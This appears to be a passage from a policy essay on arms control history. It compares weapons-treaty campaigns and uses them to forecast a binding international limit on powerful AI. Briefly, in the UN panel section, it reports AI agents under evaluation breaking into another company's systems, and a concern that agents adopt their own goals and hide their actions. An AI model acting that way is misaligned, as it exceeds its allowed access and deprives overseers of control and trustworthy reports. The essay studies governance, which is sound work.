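Of the eleven campaigns, five produced a rule within ten years, two took decades and four are still going. Scholars have proposed many reasons for such differences, but most were meant to explain why states adopt a rule and then keep to it, and may not explain how quickly they adopt it.

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, the legal scholar Watts (2015) reviewed attempts to restrict weapons from the crossbow to the atomic bomb and identified six criteria: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility (whether field hospitals can treat the wounds), disruptiveness and notoriety. Another legal scholar, Crootof (2015), listed eight traits that successful bans tend to share in *The Killer Robots Are Here*. In their CNAS paper, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth built on both lists and grouped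 the causes under desirability (how much states want a limit) and feasibility (whether they could make one work).

| Cause | Watts | Crootof | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Effective and widely deployed weapons resist rules | Bans are easier if a weapon is ineffective or has a substitute | Value counts against a limit |
| Suffering | Bans are easier if doctors cannot treat the wounds | Needless injury and indiscriminate harm help a little | Horror counts in favour of a limit |
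| Public concern | Notoriety helps | Campaigns help but do not decide | Stigma can grow over time |
| Wording | | Clear and narrow bans do better | Simple lines that armies can follow do better |
| Earlier rules | | Help, unless the weapon becomes more useful | Help |
| Checking | | Others should be able to spot violations | States must be able to see whether others comply |
| Who must agree | Powers rarely manage to ban weapons that threaten their position | The weapon's owners must commit | The fewer states needed, the better |

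Watts found a mixed record on novelty, and conceded that politics, timing and personalities may matter more than any feature of the weapon. In a follow-up, *Autonomous weapons* (2016), Watts applied the criteria to these weapons and predicted that states were unlikely to accept a meaningful rule soon. That prediction has been right for ten years, but a forecaster who ignored the criteria and assumed that treaties are rare would have been right too.

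### Military value

A government gives up a weapon more easily if it loses little by doing so. Watts and CNAS both treat this as probably the most important factor. Watts adds that armies especially value weapons that can hit enemies they could not otherwise reach. Incendiary weapons, for example, can burn soldiers out of fortified positions, and they remain legal against soldiers despite long campaigns to outlaw them. Crootof quotes a 1928 writer who thought states restrict weapons "in inverse proportion, more or less, to [their] effectiveness".

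The bans on blinding lasers and germ weapons fit this pattern, since the American government had concluded that it could do without both. The partial test ban also fits, because the superpowers could keep testing underground.

Gas fits the pattern less well. CNAS points out that even the threat of it forces soldiers to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. Most states have given it up anyway, though the ban took 24 years.

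Landmines and cluster munitions are the hardest cases to explain, because armies valued both and yet each ban took only about five years. The treaties were quick because the countries that most wanted to keep the weapons stayed out. Crootof counted the mine treaty as a possible exception to the rule about effective weapons, partly because the United States had promised in 2014 to stop making banned mines and move towards joining. The United States has since reversed that policy, and five members have left the treaty. Bennett notes that an obsolete weapon can regain its military value, as mines and cluster munitions arguably have in Ukraine. Military value is therefore a better guide to which states will join a ban and stay in it than to how soon a treaty will be agreed.

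### Shocks

Bennett concluded that governments nearly always start work on a treaty in response to a disaster or an imminent threat. Changing a country's position on a weapon means overruling the departments that want it, and leaders seldom bother until something frightens them. India's 1974 nuclear test, for example, led governments to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear exports. The partial test ban came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the cluster munitions talks began a few months after the 2006 Lebanon war.

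Ten years passed between the first big chlorine attack, in 1915, and the Geneva Protocol, and the ban on blinding laser weapons followed no disaster. Some shocks also stop talks. Interviewees told Bennett that the United States and the Soviet Union abandoned talks on a ban on anti-satellite weapons because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Even a vivid warning may not bring a treaty quickly. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) describes the missile that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. Military Times investigated and blamed out-of-date data in an AI targeting system. Nine months later, the CCW's members still could not agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The system advised people rather than choosing targets alone, so it was not quite the kind of weapon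 they were discussing.

Wars and accidents happen in every decade, so anyone looking back from a treaty will probably find a shock to credit for it. A fair test would also count the shocks that led to no treaty, but Bennett's sample consists of ten finished treaties and so leaves them out.

### A way round the veto

When states can vote, no single government can block a text. Wan, Tefera and colleagues identify four ways the Oslo Process on cluster munitions departed from CCW practice: states agreed on the goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. Because these changes were made together, we can't tell from this case how much of the speed came from voting.

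Changing forum clearly shortens the last stage, but campaigns that did so were no quicker overall. The General Assembly adopted the full test ban within weeks of India's veto in Geneva, and the Arms Trade Treaty within a week of the treaty conference being blocked. Five of the twelve finished treaties reached a text after supporters left a deadlocked consensus forum: the full test ban, landmines, cluster munitions, the arms trade and the 2017 nuclear ban. These five took a median of nine and a half years from the start of the campaign, compared with just over nine for the other seven. Supporters also need time to gather a majority before they can use it.

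Assembly votes may help indirectly. Some of Bennett's interviewees said negotiators cite earlier resolutions when talks get difficult. Others thought the votes only reflect what governments have already decided. Interviewees who had worked more closely with UN bodies tended to value these votes less.

### Agreement among leading powers

Two powers can settle a text faster than a hundred states can, then press their allies to accept it. They may also do so for their own benefit. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. That argument fits the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) well, and Kennedy hoped the partial test ban would hold back China. According to Bennett's interviews and treaty research, the 2017 nuclear ban was the only treaty on weapons of mass destruction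 that the five permanent members of the Security Council had not started.

Agreement among major powers isn't always enough. The United States and Russia both backed the full nuclear test ban in 1996, but India blocked it. The four powers that have announced an end to making bomb material wanted treaty talks, but Pakistan blocked them. Watts gives older examples of a dominant power failing to ban a weapon that threatened it, such as Britain, which repeatedly tried to outlaw submarines.

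Great-power agreement doesn't explain much either. Crootof calls state commitment the best indicator of whether a ban will succeed, but also says that the other traits help produce that commitment. A forecaster who knew that Washington and Beijing would agree on an AI rule would already know most of what they were trying to predict.

### Clear lines

Crootof favors precise wording because states know what they are giving up when they ratify, have less reason to research related weapons, and can usually spot another country's violations. Narrow wording helps too. A 1907 declaration against dropping explosives from balloons also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", and Crootof thinks more states might have ratified it without that phrase. CNAS adds that total bans last better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, such as the failed limits on submarines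 and bombers. Complicated rules can survive between two countries in peacetime.

All this concerns whether states obey a rule more than how fast they write one. A ban on every nuclear explosion is about as clear as a rule can be, yet it took 42 years. According to Bennett, negotiators argued until the end about which tests it should cover. Crootof's main example of clarity, the list of chemicals in the gas treaty, is a poor one because the ban covers unlisted chemicals too.

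Narrow scope is a more plausible reason that some rules came quickly. Neither the laser protocol nor the partial test ban prohibited the uses that governments would have fought hardest to keep.

### Drafts that wait for an opening

An existing text saves drafters work. In *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic apply this argument to autonomous weapons, warning that writing law from scratch could slow the talks. CNAS traces the bans on gas and germs back to ancient taboos on poison, and the cluster munitions treaty back to the mine treaty.

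Such preparation is central to Bennett's account, in which technical work often precedes a political opening by decades. Some states worked for 30 years on ways to verify a gas ban before there was a treaty. Bennett concluded that officials should keep preparing even when no treaty looks possible, since an opening may come suddenly and close again. States rarely added protocols to the ten treaties he studied, which suggests that the opening closes once a treaty is finished.

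The failed talks on germ weapons inspections support that last point, since negotiators had the new gas treaty as a model and ten years to adapt it. Changes in technology can also remove the advantage of having an earlier agreement to build on. Crootof notes that states were fairly willing to ban bombing from balloons, but much less willing once they had aeroplanes.

A ready draft therefore shortens the last stage but does not make the opening come sooner. Bennett's sample also leaves out drafts that have not yet been adopted, such as the Russian and Chinese text on weapons in space.

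### Inspections

Arms control deals are rare, even though most states would be better off with a deal than with an arms race. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But inspectors also see other things, such as how to attack the base they are visiting.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it. Without inspectors, a deal is possible only if

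δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

τ is the chance that the rival's spies and satellites detect an attempt to arm, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds. S is what the two states save by avoiding a conflict or an arms race, G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than if it were caught, k is the cost of arming, and δ is the weight states give to the next round. The left side is what a cheater can expect to lose by being found out, either when the weapon appears or when the rival detects the attempt. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

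If τ is too low, inspectors can raise it. But past some point the rival learns so much that it would do better to attack or arm itself than to keep the deal. When one side needs more openness than the other can safely allow, the two can't reach a deal.

Coe and Vaynman test this on three arms races, which account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors even after suspending its weapons programmes, because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. The three cases are good evidence that the problem is real, though they don't show how often it is decisive.

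The need for a new inspection body separates the slow campaigns from the quick ones more clearly than any other cause. Ten of the twelve finished treaties created no such body, and each took ten years and three months or less. The other two, which banned chemical weapons and all nuclear tests, took 24 and 42 years. The campaigns for germ weapons inspections and for a verified halt to the production of bomb material are still unfinished after 35 and 33 years. The NPT does rely on inspectors, but they came from an existing agency, and the nuclear powers that wrote the treaty did not have to admit them.

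Leaving out inspections doesn't guarantee a quick agreement, though, as the stalled talks on autonomous weapons show. Governments also sometimes demand inspections they don't want. Bennett's interviewees said that American negotiators praised on-site inspections for poison gas because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse, and had to reverse their position when it agreed. Some of the delay that seems to come from inspections was due to governments' reluctance.

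The type of technology affects how intrusive inspections must be. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe look at how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and at how widely armies and industry use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and letting them see more gives away more secrets when the technology is widely used. Technologies with both problems, such as drones and cyber weapons, have almost no arms control. Satellites have both problems too. In the talks on anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet side kept asking for limits to cover the American space shuttle, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. That dispute had stalled the talks before the invasion of Afghanistan.

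Biotechnology is the exception, with a treaty but no inspectors. According to the defence site War on the Rocks, inspection is difficult because a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The site adds that talks on inspections also failed because of ordinary political disputes, including over commercial secrets and exports.

States tend to check one another more closely when the weapons are more dangerous, but politics also matters. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, and the paper attributes the exceptions to the politics of the time. START I, the 1991 American and Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 59, while the germ weapons treaty scored 19. Agreements between two countries had the strongest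 checks. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, so small differences mean little.

### The 1990s

Some of Bennett's interviewees called the 1990s a golden age of arms control. Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by who checks compliance. Nearly 40 per cent have no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of the two, New START, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

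They think that strong inspections require mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Bennett's interviewees thought trust mattered less, because rivals sign treaties out of self-interest and build trust afterwards. The Soviet Union's 1987 change of policy on inspections could support either view.

States adopted four of the seven main treaties between September 1992 and September 1997. The campaigns behind them started in 1954, 1968, 1986 and 1992, so they took 42, 24, 9 and 5 years. If the end of the Cold War made all four treaties possible, the differences in duration mostly reflect when each campaign began.

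This makes the average campaign look slow, because four old ones finished together. Those four took a mean of 20 years, compared with under six for the other three that finished. It also makes success look more likely than it may be at other times. If those four campaigns were still running today, the survival curve for the eleven would stop falling at 73 per cent and never reach the 50 per cent needed for a median.

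Like the 1990s, the years from 1963 to 1976 were a good period for treaties. Five of the twelve date from then, in the middle of the Cold War, and both superpowers supported all five. None of the twelve dates from the next sixteen years, although states did adopt the CCW in 1980. Treaties seem to come in clusters, so an average over all the years is little help in predicting when the next cluster will start.

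### Causes that arrive together

| Treaty | Adopted | Campaign | New inspection body | Supporters left a deadlocked forum | Both leading powers joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | 1963 | 9 years 4 months | No | No | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | 9 years 2 months | No | No | Yes |
| NPT | 1968 | 9 years 8 months | No | No | Yes |
| Germ weapons | 1971 | 3 years 4 months | No | No | Yes |
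| Environmental modification | 1976 | 2 years 4 months | No | No | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | 1992 | 24 years | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blinding lasers | 1995 | 9 years | No | No | Yes |
| Full test ban | 1996 | 42 years 5 months | Yes | Yes | No |
| Landmines | 1997 | just under 5 years | No | Yes | No |
| Cluster munitions | 2008 | 4½ years | No | Yes | No |
| Arms trade | 2013 | 9½ years | No | Yes | No |
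| Nuclear weapons ban | 2017 | 10 years 3 months | No | Yes | No |

The last two columns show opposite patterns, and both change in 1996. Leaving a consensus forum may drive leading powers away, or those powers may have stopped accepting such rules, forcing supporters to go elsewhere. The full test ban is some evidence for the second explanation, since the United States and Russia both signed it and the trouble came at ratification. But twelve treaties are too few to separate the effect of the forum from the effect of the period.

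The effect of inspections is also hard to separate from that of military value. The two treaties with new inspection bodies covered chemical weapons and nuclear tests, which governments wanted to keep more than they wanted to keep biological weapons or blinding lasers. The effects of ready drafts and good timing are hard to separate too, because the chemical weapons and test ban texts matured just as the Cold War ended.

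Comparing pairs of similar cases is more useful here than looking at the full list. The same 1995 conference considered bans on blinding lasers and landmines, but only the laser ban succeeded there. Forum and period can't explain that difference, but military value probably does. Biological and chemical weapons shared a forum and a starting date but differed in both military value and inspections, so comparing them can't separate the effects of those two factors.

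## What a binding AI rule would be, and where things stand

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted a binding AI treaty in May 2024. A forecasting question that accepts any binding rule and treats adoption as the end point has therefore already been answered. But most people who ask about "an AI treaty" mean something else, usually a limit on how powerful AI systems may become or a deal between the United States and China.

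### Four rules people call an AI treaty

| Rule | What states would promise | Closest past cases | Campaign to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad convention on AI and human rights | To apply shared principles through their own laws | Arms Trade Treaty | 9½ years |
| Ban on particular uses | Never to use AI for certain purposes, such as choosing whom to kill | Ban on using gas | 3½ to 6½ years |
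| | | Blinding lasers | 9 years |
| Limits on training powerful systems | To cap or inspect the development of the strongest AI | Chemical weapons | 24 years |
| | | Full test ban | 42 years |
| | | Halt to making bomb material | unfinished after 33 years |
| US-China agreement | Whatever the two governments will accept | Partial test ban | 9 years 4 months |
| | | 150-kiloton limit | 20 years |

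Weapons treaties are the weakest precedent for the broad convention, because none is much like a human rights treaty. The Arms Trade Treaty comes nearest, since it also leaves each government to apply common standards to lawful activity. Bans on particular uses of AI have the closest precedents. Of the campaigns for such bans, the one against autonomous weapons, now in its fourteenth year, is the most advanced.

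Developers train an AI model by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and more calculation tends to produce a more capable model. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the treaty proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate any model whose training used more than a set number of calculations. These thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold difference. Existing laws were looser, with thresholds of 10²⁵ for the European Union's strictest duties and 10²⁶ for a reporting rule under President Biden.

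Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could develop AI, and a few add a limit that nobody would be allowed to exceed. One draft treaty set that limit at 2.5 × 10²⁵ calculations, which leading companies have since passed. Under Scholefield and colleagues' own proposal, auditors from a network of national AI safety institutes would examine models above a threshold, along with the developer's security and management, and could order a pause if they judged the risk unacceptable.

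The nearest weapons precedent for a cap on training is the stalled treaty on bomb material. Both would control an essential ingredient that also has peaceful uses. The joint laboratory has an older precedent, the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946. The plan would have given an international body control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

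### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe set up a committee to study the idea of an AI treaty in September 2019, and a second committee drafted the text from 2022. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the 46 member states negotiated alongside the European Union and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, four years and eight months after the work began.

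The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and ten parties signed that day, including the United States, Britain and the EU (Eunews, 2024). Members must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which includes assessing risks and offering remedies to people AI has harmed. The convention doesn't cover national defence, and it sets no limit on how powerful AI may become.

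Governments can also choose whether to apply the convention's principles to private firms or deal with those firms through "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU chose the first option and Ukraine the second, according to the declarations reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU says it will meet its obligations mainly through the AI Act, a law it had already passed.

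The convention has 21 signatories, but by late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. It needs four more ratifications to reach the required five, and at least three of those four must come from Council of Europe members. It then takes effect at the start of the month following a three-month wait. Even if all four governments ratified this month, it would not be law until April 2027, almost three years after adoption. That pace is ordinary, since the median wait for the seven weapons treaties was two years and nine months.

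The treaty does not yet pass the leading-power test. The United States has signed but not ratified, and China has not signed.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI that cannot make law, a panel of 40 scientists and an annual meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. In September it published a shorter brief on an incident that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises its conclusions. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods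 can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do.

Tony Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), he warns that panels like the UN's lose authority if they can't keep both their scientific independence and governments' support. The 1958 scientists' meeting on nuclear tests is a useful comparison because the experts agreed on what instruments could detect, but governments then argued for years about who would run them.

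Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). The chairs' summary reported wide agreement on protecting children and on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, but continuing differences over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) explains that a meeting has more legitimacy when every country attends, but the countries then struggle to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator.

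The second Global Dialogue on AI will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also hold talks to reach "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. These will inform a UN review that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Even if the chairs succeed, governments will have a list of shared priorities but no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

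### The call for red lines

In September 2025, as world leaders gathered at the UN, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. Their examples included control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that copy themselves without human approval.

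That gave governments about 15 months, the time it took to get from the launch of the Oslo Process to a cluster munitions treaty. But the Norwegian government launched that process, chose who came and offered a venue. The signatories of the red lines call could do none of this, and no government did so for them. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement.

### Washington and Beijing

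After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that China's calls the technology AI.

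The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1963 to set up, five weeks before they finished negotiating the partial test ban. That is an encouraging precedent, but by then they had been discussing a test ban for almost five years.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him saying in one place that the agreement covers "any military decisions" and in another that it covers only "major" operations. A rule limited to major operations would leave armies free to let a drone choose its own target.

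More than a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

As of 5 December 2026, none of these instruments legally binds any government:

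| Instrument | Status | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Adopted in 2024, one ratification of the five needed | April 2027 at the earliest for entry into force |
| CCW work on autonomous weapons | Experts have a mandate to draft an instrument | End of 2028 |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Advice and discussion | May 2027 |
| Call for red lines | Private appeal | 31 December 2026 |
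| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Announced by both governments | Leaders meet in mid-December |
| US-China understanding on military AI | Described by Bessent, with no details of how it would work | Leaders meet in mid-December |

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, is the strictest AI law that binds several countries at once. The EU's own institutions passed it and can enforce it through courts, so it isn't a treaty of the kind counted here. Its rules for companies also apply to foreign firms that sell AI in the EU.

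### When the campaign for AI limits began

The Council of Europe convention has a clear beginning and end. The campaign to limit powerful AI is harder to date.

| Possible start | Date | Age on 5 December 2026 | Nine years old | 24 years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles | January 2017 | almost 10 years | January 2026 | January 2041 |
| Letter calling for a pause | March 2023 | 3 years 8 months | March 2032 | March 2047 |
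| Statement on extinction risk | May 2023 | 3 years 6 months | May 2032 | May 2047 |
| Call for red lines | September 2025 | 1 year 2 months | September 2034 | September 2049 |

The median length is nine years for finished campaigns and 24 years when unfinished ones are included. The last two columns show when the AI campaign would reach each age. These dates are not treaty forecasts.

In 2017 researchers meeting at Asilomar, in California, drew up 23 principles for AI, one of which was that systems able to improve themselves should be under strict safety controls. The principles were a statement of values, and nobody followed them with a sustained push for an international limit, so they are closer to a first proposal, like the Red Cross draft of 1957 on landmines, than to the start of a campaign. If the campaign were dated from 2017, it would already have lasted longer than five of the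 seven successful weapons campaigns.

The letters of 2023 did not call for a treaty either. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a halt if the laboratories refused. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

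The best starting point is 2023 because of what followed. Campaigners founded groups to demand a pause, researchers began publishing draft treaties, and in November more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged at a British summit that AI risks called for international cooperation. Nehru's 1954 speech counts as the start of the test ban campaign for the same reason. A stricter forecaster could start in 2025, since the red lines call was the first prominent appeal to set governments a deadline for an international agreement. That would make the anniversaries only two and a half years later, whereas starting in 2017 would make them six years earlier.

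### How far the comparison with weapons holds

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the analogy object that AI is general-purpose, digital, hard to detect, fast-changing and developed by private firms, and that experts dispute its risks. Hatz replies that the comparison is still useful because it provides concepts and warnings about approaches that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

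That defence works for people designing policy, who can use a warning even if the two technologies are very different. Forecasters can use a median of nine years only if the things that made past campaigns quick or slow affect AI in roughly the same way.

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but companies build the leading AI systems. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that companies competing for the lead may undervalue national interests. A treaty would bind states, which would then have to control the companies through their own laws. Governments already do this with chemical firms, which accept international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The chemical industry supported that treaty, but its firms did not depend on selling poison gas. AI companies have more reason to resist a cap on training,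 because it would restrict their main product.

**General-purpose use.** Many of the compounds in poison gas also had industrial uses, so the gas treaty banned chemicals according to purpose. The same approach could work for a ban on particular uses of AI, though a user can change an AI system's purpose just by giving it new instructions. A cap on training would avoid this problem because it would apply to both civilian and military systems. But governments would give up medical and economic benefits along with the danger, which no weapons treaty has required on anything like this scale.

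**Few chip suppliers.** AI looks easier to control than most weapons in this respect, because advanced chips come from a handful of companies. Scholefield and colleagues also cite research that describes computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Researchers often compare chips to the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors track.

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites estimates that the West's hold on these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years. A campaign that started in 2023 and took the median nine years would finish in 2032, when much of that hold might be gone. Existing controls also leak. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through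 cloud services.

**Checking compliance.** Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors measured neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Researchers can partly decode what happens inside a model, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

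Behavioural tests have limits too. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British government's AI institute, which says its tests cannot certify that a system is safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who notes that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer biology questions may still be little help to someone trying to make a weapon.

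The difficulty of inspection depends on the rule. Inspectors enforcing a cap on computing would have to measure how much a developer used, which is more like counting missiles than judging a model's behavior. Inspectors enforcing a safety standard would need tests that don't exist yet. Either kind of inspection would probably be slow to negotiate, as it was for poison gas and nuclear testing.

**Disputed harm.** Landmine campaigners could introduce diplomats to people who had lost legs. Some of the harms people fear from AI have not happened, and experts disagree about whether they will. Weapons campaigns have faced similar problems. States banned blinding lasers when there were hardly any victims, and the American agency in charge of nuclear tests denied for years that fallout hurt anyone. But in both cases people agreed about what the harm would be, while the worst AI scenarios involve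 systems that nobody has built. The incident at Hugging Face gives campaigners a real example, though the UN panel treated it cautiously and does not predict a severe loss of control.

Fujimoto and Benz observe that nuclear weapons developed over decades, while AI can change substantially during a single negotiation. Nine years ago OpenAI had not released its first GPT model. Any computing threshold written into a treaty could be obsolete before the treaty took effect, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Some researchers want to revise thresholds every couple of months, and one draft treaty provides for a yearly meeting in Geneva.

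Governments have struggled to agree on updates. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and sensitive technology, works by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked changes to the control lists. The gas treaty depends less on updates because its definition covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. An AI treaty would probably need a similarly broad definition, or a technical body that could change the numbers without every member's agreement.

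The chip supply makes control easier, but most of the other differences make it harder. The pace of AI development makes rules harder to write, though it could also frighten governments into writing them sooner.

### The case for speed

At the launch of the UN panel's first report, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations (2026)). He argued that the more AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and the public will have in what happens. The panel described a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence to govern AI well but may find it is too late to act once the evidence is clear (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)).

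Speed may also matter because political openings close. According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals for nuclear control that would normally have looked naive. The Cold War then made agreement impossible. The weeks before the Washington summit in September 2026 looked a little like such an opening, as prominent people in technology and politics called for stricter rules.

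This is a good reason for governments to hurry, but weaker evidence that they will. The Baruch Plan failed despite the shock of Hiroshima. Hatz reports one explanation, that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. China could see a cap on AI training the same way if the United States were ahead when the cap took effect.

### The case for waiting

Fujimoto and Benz support arms control for military AI but think it may be too early, because countries are still working out how AI affects their security. They favour starting with confidence-building measures, in which rivals reduce risk by sharing information instead of accepting limits. The incident channel agreed in September is one such measure.

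The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) offers another argument for patience. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. They doubt that governments will agree on a comparable AI treaty until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

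Rival states can work together while they wait for a binding rule. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) looked for research that rivals could share without handing over military secrets or making each other's AI more capable. They found that verification methods were among the most suitable. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1988, when they jointly measured nuclear explosions.

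The weakness of this approach is that nobody knows how long AI will take to reach the point where mistakes are irreversible. Waiting did little harm in the nuclear test talks compared with the harm it could do here, if the people most worried about AI are right. Still, the more carefully governments prepare now, the less they will have to invent if a chance to agree on a binding rule comes.

### The case against AI arms control

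Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argue that any AI treaty would harm the United States. They say that American courts would enforce it while the Chinese Communist Party ignored it, and that China would gain from any slowdown because it is behind. They also argue that inspectors could not check compliance, since the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They want the United States to act alone to deny China chips, software and expertise, and put the chance that any treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocracies at "essentially zero".

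History gives them some support. Germany broke the limits on its forces after the First World War, and the Soviet Union ran a huge germ weapons programme while it belonged to the treaty banning such weapons. But other agreements between enemies held. Neither superpower resumed nuclear testing in the atmosphere after 1963.

Their argument about inspections also conflicts with their own policy. They say that nobody could inspect or cap computing power, yet export controls work only if officials can keep track of the same chips. Tracking good enough to deny chips to China could also help to verify a treaty, and if tracking is as poor as the smuggling cases they describe suggest, denial won't work for long either. They are more convincing on motive, because a government that expects to win a race has little reason to agree to slow down.

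For a forecaster, whether Dodge and Hochberg are right matters less than whether people in power agree with them. People in power seemed to agree in February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. But nineteen months later, the same administration agreed to set up a channel with Beijing for AI incidents.

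## Turning the record into a forecast

A forecaster needs a precise question to get a probability from the weapons record. The question here is whether states will adopt a binding international limit on how powerful AI may become or how developers may train it. The Council of Europe's convention sets no such limit, so it doesn't count. For this forecast, the campaign starts with the May 2023 statement on extinction risk. By 5 December 2026, states had adopted no such limit.

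### From the curve to a probability

The AI campaign is 3.5 years old. It will be 7.6 at the end of 2030 and 12.6 at the end of 2035. On the survival curve for the eleven weapons campaigns, 91 per cent still had no rule at 3.5 years, 73 per cent at 7.6 years and 55 per cent at 12.6 years.

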